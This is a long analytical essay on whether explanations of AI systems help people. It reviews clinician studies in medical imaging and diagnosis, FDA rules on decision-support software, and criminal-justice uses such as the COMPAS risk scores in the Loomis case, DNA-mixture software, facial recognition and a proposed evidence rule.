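Andreas Holzinger and colleagues introduced the word "causability" in 2019 for how well an explanation helps a human expert understand causes. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, describe it as a bridge between models, which link features to predictions through correlations, and people, who tend to think in causes and effects. Causability therefore depends on both the explanation and the person receiving it, much as usability depends on both the tool and its user. The same chart could have high causability for a lung specialist and none for a patient.

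The pneumonia model shows a weakness in the idea of causability. A specialist who sees that asthma lowered the predicted risk may work out the true cause, which is the extra care that patients with asthma received. Someone else may conclude that asthma protects the lungs and feel they understand the cause just as well. Holzinger and colleagues later proposed measuring causability with a ten-item questionnaire, which could give both people the same score. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to check whether their causal beliefs were true.

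*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, the 2026 review by Martina Mattioli and Marcello Pelillo, argues that a medical explanation should also support intervention, suit its audience, and come with evidence about whether it produces justified trust or misplaced confidence. They draw on the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, who argue that a causal claim in medicine needs evidence both that the outcome varies with the supposed cause and that a mechanism connects them. The claim that asthma protects pneumonia patients has only the first kind of evidence, so a doctor who applied this standard would have been suspicious of it.

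Mattioli and Pelillo think only some medical explanations have to be causal. They suggest that feature attributions may be enough for communicating a risk, while a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs a what-if explanation or a mechanism. They also note that the useful causes depend on the setting. Emergency doctors look for something they can change immediately, whereas doctors in preventive medicine look for distant causes such as diet and inherited risk.

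Their example of a better explanation does not fully meet their own standard. It is a system that slightly alters a chest X-ray until a pneumonia classifier changes its answer. The altered image shows which shadows the classifier responds to, and that could help a doctor decide whether to override it. But to support a choice of treatment, a what-if statement has to describe a change to the patient rather than to the image, and researchers usually need trials or a well-supported causal model to establish what such a change would do.

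### What clinicians report about explanations

Many studies of explanations of medical AI ask clinicians for their opinions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured understanding, 25 reported that explanations improved it, and 24 of the 33 that measured trust reported a positive effect on trust.

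Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared three kinds of explanation for a model much like the one behind our ward alarm. The model, a neural network, used 55 measurements recorded over time to estimate the chance that a hospital patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic patients the model had flagged as high-risk. For each patient, the clinicians ranked the five signs they thought best indicated the danger. They then saw a feature attribution, a what-if explanation and a rule, in random order, and could revise their ranking after each.

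The clinicians also rated, from −2 to +2, how much they agreed that each explanation increased their trust in the model's predictions and their understanding of how the model made them.

| Explanation | Increased trust | Increased understanding | Average changes to the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| What-if | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Rule | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

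Brown and colleagues recommend prioritising attributions. Their results support this if the aim is to please clinicians, but the researchers did not test whether anyone could predict the model's output or recognise a false alarm. An expert had checked that all five patients looked high-risk, so the clinicians had no obviously wrong alert to reject.

The changes to the rankings are the experiment's closest measure of behaviour, and they may not have been improvements. The explanations described what had influenced the model, but clinicians used them to revise their views about what was dangerous for the patient. If the model had treated asthma as a good sign, clinicians who used its explanations this way could have come to believe the same.

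In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses about a tool that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar cases, and expected to need them less as they got used to a tool and learned how useful it was. People come to trust a colleague in roughly the same way, although a familiar tool can still fail when the mix of patients changes.

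Rahman and colleagues also showed the interviewees explanations from two methods that gave different main factors for the same alert. In one case, only one of the explanations included the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's existing warning system. The interviewees were not very concerned about such disagreements, provided the alert was accurate. But all the alerts in the exercise were accurate, and a doctor on a real ward has to act before knowing whether the alert is correct. If lactate is in doubt and only one of two explanations includes it, the disagreement matters a great deal.

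Clinicians can also misjudge their own understanding. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six kinds of explanation.

### Whether explanations improve diagnoses

A fair test of explanations compares clinicians who see only the AI's answer with clinicians who see the same answer and an explanation. If researchers compare clinicians who see both only with clinicians working without the AI, they may credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the answer.

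In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested what an explanation adds to an AI's diagnosis. They asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, then with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists already look for, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge, and outlined where the AI had found them. The AI diagnosed melanoma when it detected at least two such features, so the explanation showed the actual basis for the diagnosis, but not how the network had recognised each feature.

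The clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and moles they classified correctly, rose from 66.2% when they worked alone to 72.3% when they saw the AI's diagnosis. Adding explanations raised it to 73.2%, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance. But the explanations increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by about 18%, so measuring only confidence and trust would have made the explanations seem clearly successful.

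A second experiment was more favourable to explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) used an improved version of the system and tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they each diagnosed 16 images. Explanations raised accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain, but less than one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

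Ud Din and colleagues also summarise an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The explanations were heatmaps, also called saliency maps.

| Participants | Alone | With the AI's answer | With answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 clinicians, melanoma | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| 76 dermatologists, melanoma | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain tumours | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

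The saliency maps did not significantly change the neurosurgeons' accuracy, and 31% of the changes of mind they prompted were mistakes. The AI alone was 88% accurate, and surgeons using it did about as well.

Chanda and colleagues give several reasons why their second melanoma experiment had a better result than their first. The AI was more accurate, it showed only the explanation it was most confident in, and the dermatologists did not also have to rate their confidence and trust. These reasons are plausible, but the difference may be due to chance. The gains were 0.9 points in the first experiment and 2.8 in the second, and the published significance tests imply that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five if explanations helped equally in both.

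In both melanoma experiments, participants also saw the explanations last, on images they had already diagnosed with the AI's help, so some of the improvement could come from a second look. In the eye-tracking experiment, dermatologists fixed their eyes on more points when explanations were present, which may mean that the explanations were useful or that the dermatologists were taking more care. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. That makes memory a less likely cause but doesn't rule out practice or extra attention.

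### Explanations written by a language model

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, avoided the problem of repeated images by showing each type of explanation to a different group. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI help. The others saw output from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

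In the table, a radiologist "followed" a wrong diagnosis if their own diagnosis matched the model's first choice. The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations from the model.

| Format | Model's first choice right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
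| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step arguments was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that showing the reasoning helps radiologists decide when to reject the model's advice. The table supports this only when we compare the arguments with the lists, because radiologists shown the arguments followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those shown a bare diagnosis.

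Part of the advantage over a bare diagnosis came from the model giving more accurate answers. GPT-4 got one more answer in 20 right when asked to reason step by step, which is worth up to 5 of the 7.2 points that separated the two groups. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this restriction excludes the cases where AI support mattered most. The experiment is good evidence for choosing step-by-step arguments over lists, but weaker evidence that the arguments helped radiologists catch mistakes.

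The failure of the lists is surprising, since doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. The radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, so asking them would not have revealed the difference.

### When the model is biased

Regulators have proposed explanations as a safeguard against faulty models. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in a randomised experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. Between April 2022 and January 2023, according to The Hospitalist, they surveyed clinicians in 13 US states. The 457 participants diagnosed the causes of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. The AI predictions they saw came from either an ordinary model or models the researchers had deliberately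 biased. One biased model, for example, overestimated the chance of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions that influenced each prediction.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The ordinary model with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 points. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. That difference of about two points could easily be due to chance, although the experiment could not rule out that explanations reduced the harm by up to seven points.

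The explanations did contain a clue. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Students noticed a similar clue, the snow, in the wolf-and-husky experiment, but they were judging a classifier after seeing ten predictions, while Jabbour's clinicians diagnosed one patient at a time. A highlighted bone suggests a fault if it appears in every elderly patient's X-ray, but may mean nothing in a single one. Heatmaps may therefore be more useful to someone auditing a model over many patients than to the doctor treating one of them.

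Other experiments point to a similar risk. In the first melanoma study, explanations raised agreement with the AI from 77.1% to 79.5% overall. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, though that increase was not statistically significant. Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong answers. Two found a benefit, two found harm, and the other two had mixed or null results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions, even though the researchers had deliberately included some wrong ones.

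### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers compared. Ud Din and colleagues count 23 of 34 studies as showing that explanations improved diagnostic decisions. These include the neurosurgeon study, for which they cite the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but almost all of that rise came from the AI's answer rather than its explanation. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read the same 912 images without heatmaps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Because there were only three readers and they had already seen every scan, we can't tell how much the heatmaps contributed.

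Results also depend on how often the AI's advice is wrong in the test. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a test, even a meaningless explanation will improve accuracy if it makes people more willing to accept advice. The same explanation could lower accuracy in Jabbour's experiment, where some of the advice was wrong.

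How much an explanation can add also depends on the medical task. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed trials of AI support and found the clearest benefits in detection. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. When an AI marks a spot on a scan, the mark already shows the radiologist what to check. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. In that trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. These doctors had to assess an argument about a whole case, so a good explanation could help them more than it would help a radiologist checking a marked spot.

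The breast-screening result supports London's view that tested accuracy can justify using a system. The trial evaluated AI support as a whole, so it cannot show whether explanations would have raised or lowered the detection rate.

The type of explanation also matters. Heatmaps have the weakness shown by Buijsman's shovel example. If the highlighted area contains both a suspicious patch of skin and a surgeon's pen mark, a doctor may assume that the AI used the patch. Chanda and colleagues designed their explanations to avoid this by naming the feature as well as its location. Ud Din and colleagues describe a similar contrast in prostate scans. In one study, ten radiologists rated heatmap-style explanations poorly, and in another, seven different radiologists did better with explanations based on clinical concepts.

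Explanations that make doctors compare cases also look promising, though the evidence comes mostly from small studies. In one experiment with 16 clinicians, showing similar past cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparison makes doctors think instead of just looking, as they can with a heatmap. Their strongest evidence for this group of methods comes from an experiment with the altered X-rays that Mattioli and Pelillo favour, but the 118 participants were not medical experts, and the researchers measured things like trust and satisfaction.

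In a breast-cancer experiment with 28 clinicians, adding tumour locations and further information to the AI's output made the output harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy. The median study in the review had ten clinicians, so many of these results may be unreliable. Only four of the 51 studies took place in real or nearly real clinical settings. In one of them, 45 emergency physicians saw an accurate model's predictions with heatmaps during routine care and did not change their diagnoses.

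### What patients are owed

A patient gives informed consent by agreeing to a treatment after learning its purpose, its risks and the alternatives. The UK Supreme Court held in 2015 that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant, or that the doctor should know this particular patient would. The standard depends on what matters to the patient, so it does not automatically require doctors to explain how an AI model works.

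Suppose our patient's new blood sample confirms the high lactate, and the doctor finds an infection. The doctor can explain that the infection is dangerous and that antibiotics usually work, and can describe their side effects. The alarm prompted the doctor to check on the patient, but the reasons for treatment no longer depend on it, so the patient doesn't need a list of feature attributions.

When a model's output is the main reason for a recommendation, the patient should know that, how often the model is wrong for people like them, and whether other evidence supports the recommendation. Suppose a model predicts that a patient's cancer will return, nothing else about the case suggests this, and the doctor recommends chemotherapy. Most people would want to know how reliable that advice is before accepting a harmful treatment. The patient also needs to know whether chemotherapy would lower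 the risk of relapse, which the model's prediction does not show.

A recommendation can also contain a judgement about what matters. A system that ranks treatments by expected survival may put a gruelling treatment first because it adds two months of life. A patient who cares more about being at home needs to know that the ranking is based only on expected survival. One sentence about the system's goal would be more useful here than a complete and faithful account of its calculations.

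Mattioli and Pelillo say that patients need a narrative in everyday language that connects their symptoms to causes they can understand. They also emphasise that patients are vulnerable and depend on their doctors' commitment to them. Patients therefore must trust their doctors to interpret AI outputs responsibly, and doctors need good grounds for relying on the system. A patient cannot check a model by reading a chart, but can reasonably ask whether the doctor agrees with the model's output and why.

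To give consent, patients must be able to weigh their options, and a comforting explanation is not enough for that. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, Alam and Mueller (2021) ran two experiments in which people imagined being patients of an AI diagnostic system. Explanations improved satisfaction mainly while the system was reconsidering a failed first diagnosis. Reasons accompanied by pictures and examples raised satisfaction and trust more than text alone. These findings are useful for designing clear explanations, but satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an explanation supports consent, because a good one may make a patient less satisfied and lead them to refuse.

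### The FDA's test of independent review

US law approaches doctors' understanding through what they can check. Since 2016, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had no authority to regulate certain decision-support software as a medical device if it meets set conditions. One is that the software must let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when they diagnose or treat a patient.

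Software that fails the test is still legal, but it remains a medical device under the FDA's authority, and its maker may have to show that it is safe and effective. The law treats review by a doctor as a partial substitute for review by a regulator. This fits the division of labour in which a certifier supplies the understanding that users lack.

The exemption is also limited to software for health professionals, so a tool that advises patients directly cannot qualify. It excludes software that analyses medical images, so the melanoma, brain-tumour and X-ray systems would fall outside it, however good their explanations were.

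The FDA's current guidance, revised in January 2026, covers what professionals need to review a software recommendation independently. The FDA recommends giving them a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and its validation results. It also recommends telling them about problems with the individual case, such as missing or unexpected inputs. The "basis" of a recommendation therefore includes evidence that the method works as well as reasons for the particular output.

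Our ward alarm would pass part of this test, because a doctor can read its whole table in a few seconds. But the FDA also considers whether the professional has time to review the output, and it has treated alarms for life-threatening conditions as devices. So the alarm would probably need regulation even though it is completely interpretable. That seems right, since a doctor running to a bedside may not stop to read the table.

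The test's main weakness is that a doctor may be able to review the basis of a recommendation and still miss what is wrong with it. Clinicians in Jabbour's study could see that a model was responding to bone density, but most of the harm from the model remained. A manufacturer could check whether independent review works by measuring how often clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones, given the time and information they would have on the ward.

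## Criminal justice: risk scores and machine evidence

A judge who imprisons someone as a likely reoffender never finds out what that person would have done if released, whereas a doctor who dismisses an alarm often finds out within hours whether that was a mistake. Courts therefore get little feedback about one of the most serious errors a risk score can cause, the imprisonment of someone who would not have reoffended. The defendant has the strongest reason to look for such an error.

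### What a recidivism score contains

Recidivism means committing another crime, and researchers usually measure it by new arrests. The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments decide how to supervise and treat offenders. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the leading American decision on risk scores, written by Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), describes the tool's inputs and outputs.

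The information comes from the person's criminal file and an interview. The risk scores depend mostly on criminal history and make limited use of factors that can change, such as drug use and criminal associates. The report on Eric Loomis listed 21 questions and answers, including his number of arrests (12) and how many times he had returned to custody while on parole (5 or more).

COMPAS produces three scores from 1 to 10, for reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Each score ranks a person against a comparison group, so an 8 means that roughly 70% of the group scored lower, not that the person has an 80% chance of committing another crime. A separate part of the COMPAS report identifies needs such as housing, work and treatment for addiction.

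Probation and parole departments used these tools first. Judges later began using them in sentencing, and by 2016 Kentucky required its judges to consider them. Judges also use risk scores to decide whom to release before trial, and parole boards use them to decide whom to release from prison.

### What Loomis asked to see

Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. He was sentenced to six years in prison and five under supervision.

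Loomis asked how COMPAS weighed each factor and turned the answers into scores. Northpointe considers this a trade secret and does not disclose it. Loomis had a constitutional due process right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he argued that he could not check its accuracy without knowing how the scores were calculated. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that he could check the 21 answers, had the same report as the judge, and could point to other facts to show that the scores were wrong.

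The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought it treated being male as a risk factor. The state thought it assessed everyone in the same way and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. The first method would give a man a higher score than a woman with an identical record, while the second might give the woman the higher score, because her record would be more unusual among women. The court did not find out which method COMPAS used. It held that taking gender into account makes the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his gender.

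The court let judges consider COMPAS scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, and setting the conditions of that supervision. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how long or harsh the sentence should be. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would work, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

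These rules are hard to follow together. Suppose a judge is sentencing two offenders who would both normally go to prison. One has a risk score of 2 and the other a score of 8, and the judge diverts only the first. The judge has used the score for a permitted purpose, but the score has also determined which of the two goes to prison.

### Whether the warnings help a judge

The court required any report containing COMPAS scores to list these limits and give five warnings:

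1. Northpointe has refused to disclose how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
2. The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
3. Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
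5. COMPAS was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

All five warnings give a judge reasons to be cautious, but none shows which scores are wrong or by how much. A judge who reads the third warning still cannot tell whether the Black defendant in court was scored too high, or whether the correct score would be 7 or 4.

A general warning about a risk tool can make a judge's decisions worse. If the tool is right about 65% of defendants and the warning leads the judge to reverse a random fifth of its predictions, the judge will be right only 59% of the time (0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2).

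Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with risk-scoring tools in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tools do not take into account. If a tool wrongly assesses 35% of people and every disagreement corrects an error, about 25% of the assessments will still be wrong.

The judges who wrote the warnings did not understand COMPAS either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding was "a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool, but the court refused it over Abrahamson's objection. She would have required trial judges to discuss a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. That would at least show what a judge thought the score meant, though a judge without the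 formula could say little about a particular score.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. She defined relying as depending on something, and considering as weighing it with other factors. But if a judge gives a score any weight, the defendant's sentence will sometimes depend on it, because the other factors will support two sentences equally and the score will decide between them.

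The trial judge later said that Loomis's sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this as evidence that the score had not been decisive. Nobody can test this what-if claim as they could test one about a model, because a judge cannot forget the score and sentence the same person again.

In practice, the decision mainly gave judges permission to use the scores. The vendor, equivant, presented it that way on its page *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, under the headline "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), describes risk assessments as a potential solution to judges' anxiety about predicting who will reoffend. The warnings may make a careful judge hesitate, but they do not remove this reason to use the scores.

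### What a defendant needs to be able to do

To challenge a score, a defendant must be able to check the inputs for errors, find out which inputs counted and how much, and argue that some of them should not count. The Loomis decision protects only the first of these.

Someone who knows the inputs to his risk score may still be unable to challenge it if he doesn't know how much each one counts. In 2016, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS rated him high-risk. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 that Rodríguez had found a wrong answer on his form. But he did not know how much weight COMPAS gave that answer, so he could not show that the mistake mattered or persuade anyone to correct it.

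Suppose a prisoner in this position has a score of 8, which counts as high risk. The mistake may have raised his score from 7, which counts as medium, or it may have made no difference. Someone could find out just by entering the correct answer and running the program again. This would reveal only his new score, and the company could keep its formula secret. A right to have a corrected form rescored would be a modest demand, and it would have given Rodríguez most of what he needed.

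Errors are probably common, because the forms are long. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 19% of forms with 21 questions will contain at least one mistake. The full COMPAS questionnaire has 137 questions, and at the same error rate about 75% of those forms would contain a mistake. Northpointe's successor says the risk score uses only six inputs, but outsiders cannot confirm this without the formula.

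Some errors lower a defendant's risk score. Rudin and two colleagues found people in COMPAS data from Florida who had long criminal records but surprisingly low violence risk scores, possibly because of mistakes in the inputs. A defendant has no reason to report such a mistake. A prosecutor or judge might notice it, but only if they know what the score should have taken into account.

A defendant also needs to know which factors counted before disputing their relevance. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested early in life and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence. Someone who lost a job because a factory closed might reasonably object to the use of unemployment, but without an explanation they would not know it had counted against them.

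### The claim that interpretable models cost no accuracy

Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, propose a right to interpretable AI in criminal cases. Brandon Garrett is a law professor, and the article extends Rudin's general case against black boxes to constitutional rights. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Defendants have rights to a fair trial and equal treatment, and secret or incomprehensible evidence makes these hard to exercise.
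2. Judges and lawmakers tolerate black boxes largely because they believe that opening them up would make them less accurate.
3. Interpretable models can be at least as accurate, especially in criminal justice, where the data contain many errors that people can catch only if they understand the model.
4. The government should therefore have to justify any use of a black box.

The third step is a claim about evidence, and researchers have tested it most thoroughly for recidivism. In the Loomis case, Abrahamson cited a 2014 study which found that a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests performed as well as COMPAS.

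In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared how often several methods correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. They used records of about 7,200 defendants from Broward County, Florida.

| Method | Inputs | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Secret | 65.4% |
| Simple regression | Seven | 66.6% |
| Simple regression | Age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |
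| More complex learned model | Seven | 65.2% |

The regressions add up weighted inputs, so anyone can work out a prediction by hand. Using data from the same county, Rudin and others found a rule list that performed about as well as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

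A 19-year-old man with no previous offences can see that this list classes him as high risk solely because of his age and sex. He can argue that a court should not punish him for either. If COMPAS scores young men in the same way, they cannot see that it does, so they cannot make this argument.

The comparison was slightly unfair to COMPAS, because Dressel and Farid fitted their regressions to people from Broward County and tested them on others from the same county, whereas Northpointe had built COMPAS for use across the country. Matias Barenstein also showed in 2019 that the journalists who compiled the data had kept too many reoffenders, which raised the apparent rate of reoffending from about 36% to 45%. This error makes the exact percentages unreliable, but it affected all the methods, so it does not suggest that COMPAS has a hidden advantage.

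In a later study, Rudin and colleagues used records from Broward County and Kentucky. Interpretable models again did about as well as black boxes. But models fitted to one place did not work well in the other, which supports the Wisconsin court's concern about using a tool that nobody had validated locally.

For recidivism, the evidence strongly supports Garrett and Rudin's claim that courts can have interpretable scores without losing accuracy. It does not show that the scores predict reoffending well. In California, a 2010 validation study found that the general COMPAS scale ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender about 70% of the time. A simple formula with the same performance would make just as many mistakes, but people could more easily see why it made them.

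### DNA mixtures

Crime laboratories use software to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people. The program calculates a likelihood ratio:

probability of the test result if the defendant's DNA is in the sample ÷ probability of the result if a stranger's DNA is there instead

A ratio above 1 counts against the defendant, and one below 1 in the defendant's favour. The calculation depends on assumptions, as a simplified example shows, in which the sample contains only one person's DNA. Everyone has two copies of the DNA at a given place in the genome, and these may be the same variant or different ones. The defendant has variants A and B, but the test of the sample detects only A. Either someone else left the sample, or the test missed B, which can happen when there is very little DNA. Suppose 10% of all copies in the population are A.

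| Chance that the test misses a copy | Probability of result if defendant left the DNA | Probability of result if a stranger did | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 1.18% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 9.00% | 2.61% | 3.4 |

The same test result slightly favours the defendant under the first assumption and the prosecution under the second. Real programs combine results from many places in the genome and must estimate how many people contributed DNA, so their assumptions can matter a great deal. A defence expert who knows the assumptions can change them and see whether the ratio still counts against the defendant.

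Garrett and Rudin report that a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the source code of its DNA software in 2016. The disclosure revealed several concerns about accuracy, and the laboratory stopped using the program. The news organisation ProPublica reported that a defence expert had found that the program sometimes left data out of its calculations without making this clear to users. In 2019 a state judge ruled that a court had been wrong to rely on the program's results, citing estimates that it reached an incorrect conclusion more than half the time for samples from four or more people.

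Source code lets a defence expert find faults and describe them to the jury, although a juror could not use the code itself as an explanation. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of the code for another program, TrueAllele.

### Facial recognition

A facial recognition program uses a neural network to turn a photograph into a long list of numbers, most of which have no meaning that a person could state. It then searches a database for the faces with the most similar lists. Rudin's case for interpretable models is weakest for images, so a right to an interpretable model might amount to a ban on facial recognition.

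However, a suspect can challenge a match without understanding the network. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. If police search a database of 10 million people, they should expect about 100 false matches, so one match from such a search is weak evidence despite the low error rate. The suspect therefore needs to know the size of the database, the program's error rate for photographs of similar quality, and who else it matched.

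Human review of a facial recognition match offers less protection than it seems to. A detective who compares the two photographs will probably see a resemblance, because the program searched for people who look alike. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after a program matched his old driving-licence photograph to an image from a shop's security camera.

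Police in Florida used a program to identify a drug seller, and it suggested Willie Allen Lynch and other people. As a defendant, Lynch asked to see the other people's photographs. An appeals court ruled against him in 2018, partly because he could not show that the photographs looked like him, which he could not do without seeing them. Rodríguez had similarly been required to prove that an error mattered without access to the information that would prove it.

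### The case for allowing black boxes

Some courts protect trade secrets because they want companies to keep developing useful tools. Garrett and Rudin quote a Pennsylvania court that refused independent scientists access to DNA software in 2012 because "it would not be possible to market" the program if it were available for free. This is a reason to limit who may see the code, but courts can still give experts access and order them to keep it confidential. The argument is especially weak for COMPAS, because a secret formula that performs no better than one using only age and previous convictions has little value to protect.

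Human judges are a kind of black box too. Bradley notes that judges and correctional officers often decide on treatment and supervision by intuition or habit, without "tested facts of any kind". In Dressel and Farid's study, people without legal training read short descriptions of defendants and predicted whether they would reoffend. They were right 62% of the time on average, slightly less often than COMPAS. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues later found in an experiment that algorithms had a larger advantage when people received no feedback on their predictions, and judges usually receive none.

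These results are a good reason to give judges statistical help, but they do not justify keeping the statistics secret, since the simple regressions did at least as well as COMPAS. Defendants can also answer a judge's concerns at the hearing or appeal against the stated reasons, even if those reasons are incomplete. They cannot respond to a secret formula in these ways.

The strongest argument for black boxes is that tests can show they are reliable, as Durán and Jongsma argued for medicine. New York's highest court took a similar view in 2022. It accepted TrueAllele's results because studies supported the program and scientists in the field accepted it, although its developer had taken part in many of the studies. According to Garrett and Rudin, the court also expected defendants to show a "particularized" need before they could see the code. This is difficult because a defendant may need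 the code to find the fault that would justify asking for it.

Reliability is easier to test for DNA software than for recidivism scores. A laboratory can mix DNA from four known people and check whether the program gets the right answer, but nobody can check whether a person in prison would have reoffended if released. The argument from tested reliability is therefore reasonable for DNA samples similar to those tested, but much weaker for predictions used to decide whom to imprison.

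### The proposed federal rule on machine evidence

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires expert testimony in US federal courts to help the judge or jury, have enough facts or data behind it, and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. If an expert uses an AI system to reach a conclusion, the court can examine the system under this rule. But it is unclear whether the rule applies when a party presents an AI output without an expert, for example through a police officer who simply "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program.

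The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would apply the same four requirements to AI evidence that a party offers without an expert (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). The committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025, then heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

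Some commenters thought the rule premature. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that prosecutors were already presenting AI evidence without experts. Critics also feared that the rule would encourage the use of AI evidence without experts. The law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

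The committee revised the rule in response. Under the new draft, a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system "reliably produced the evidence". In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof of reliability.

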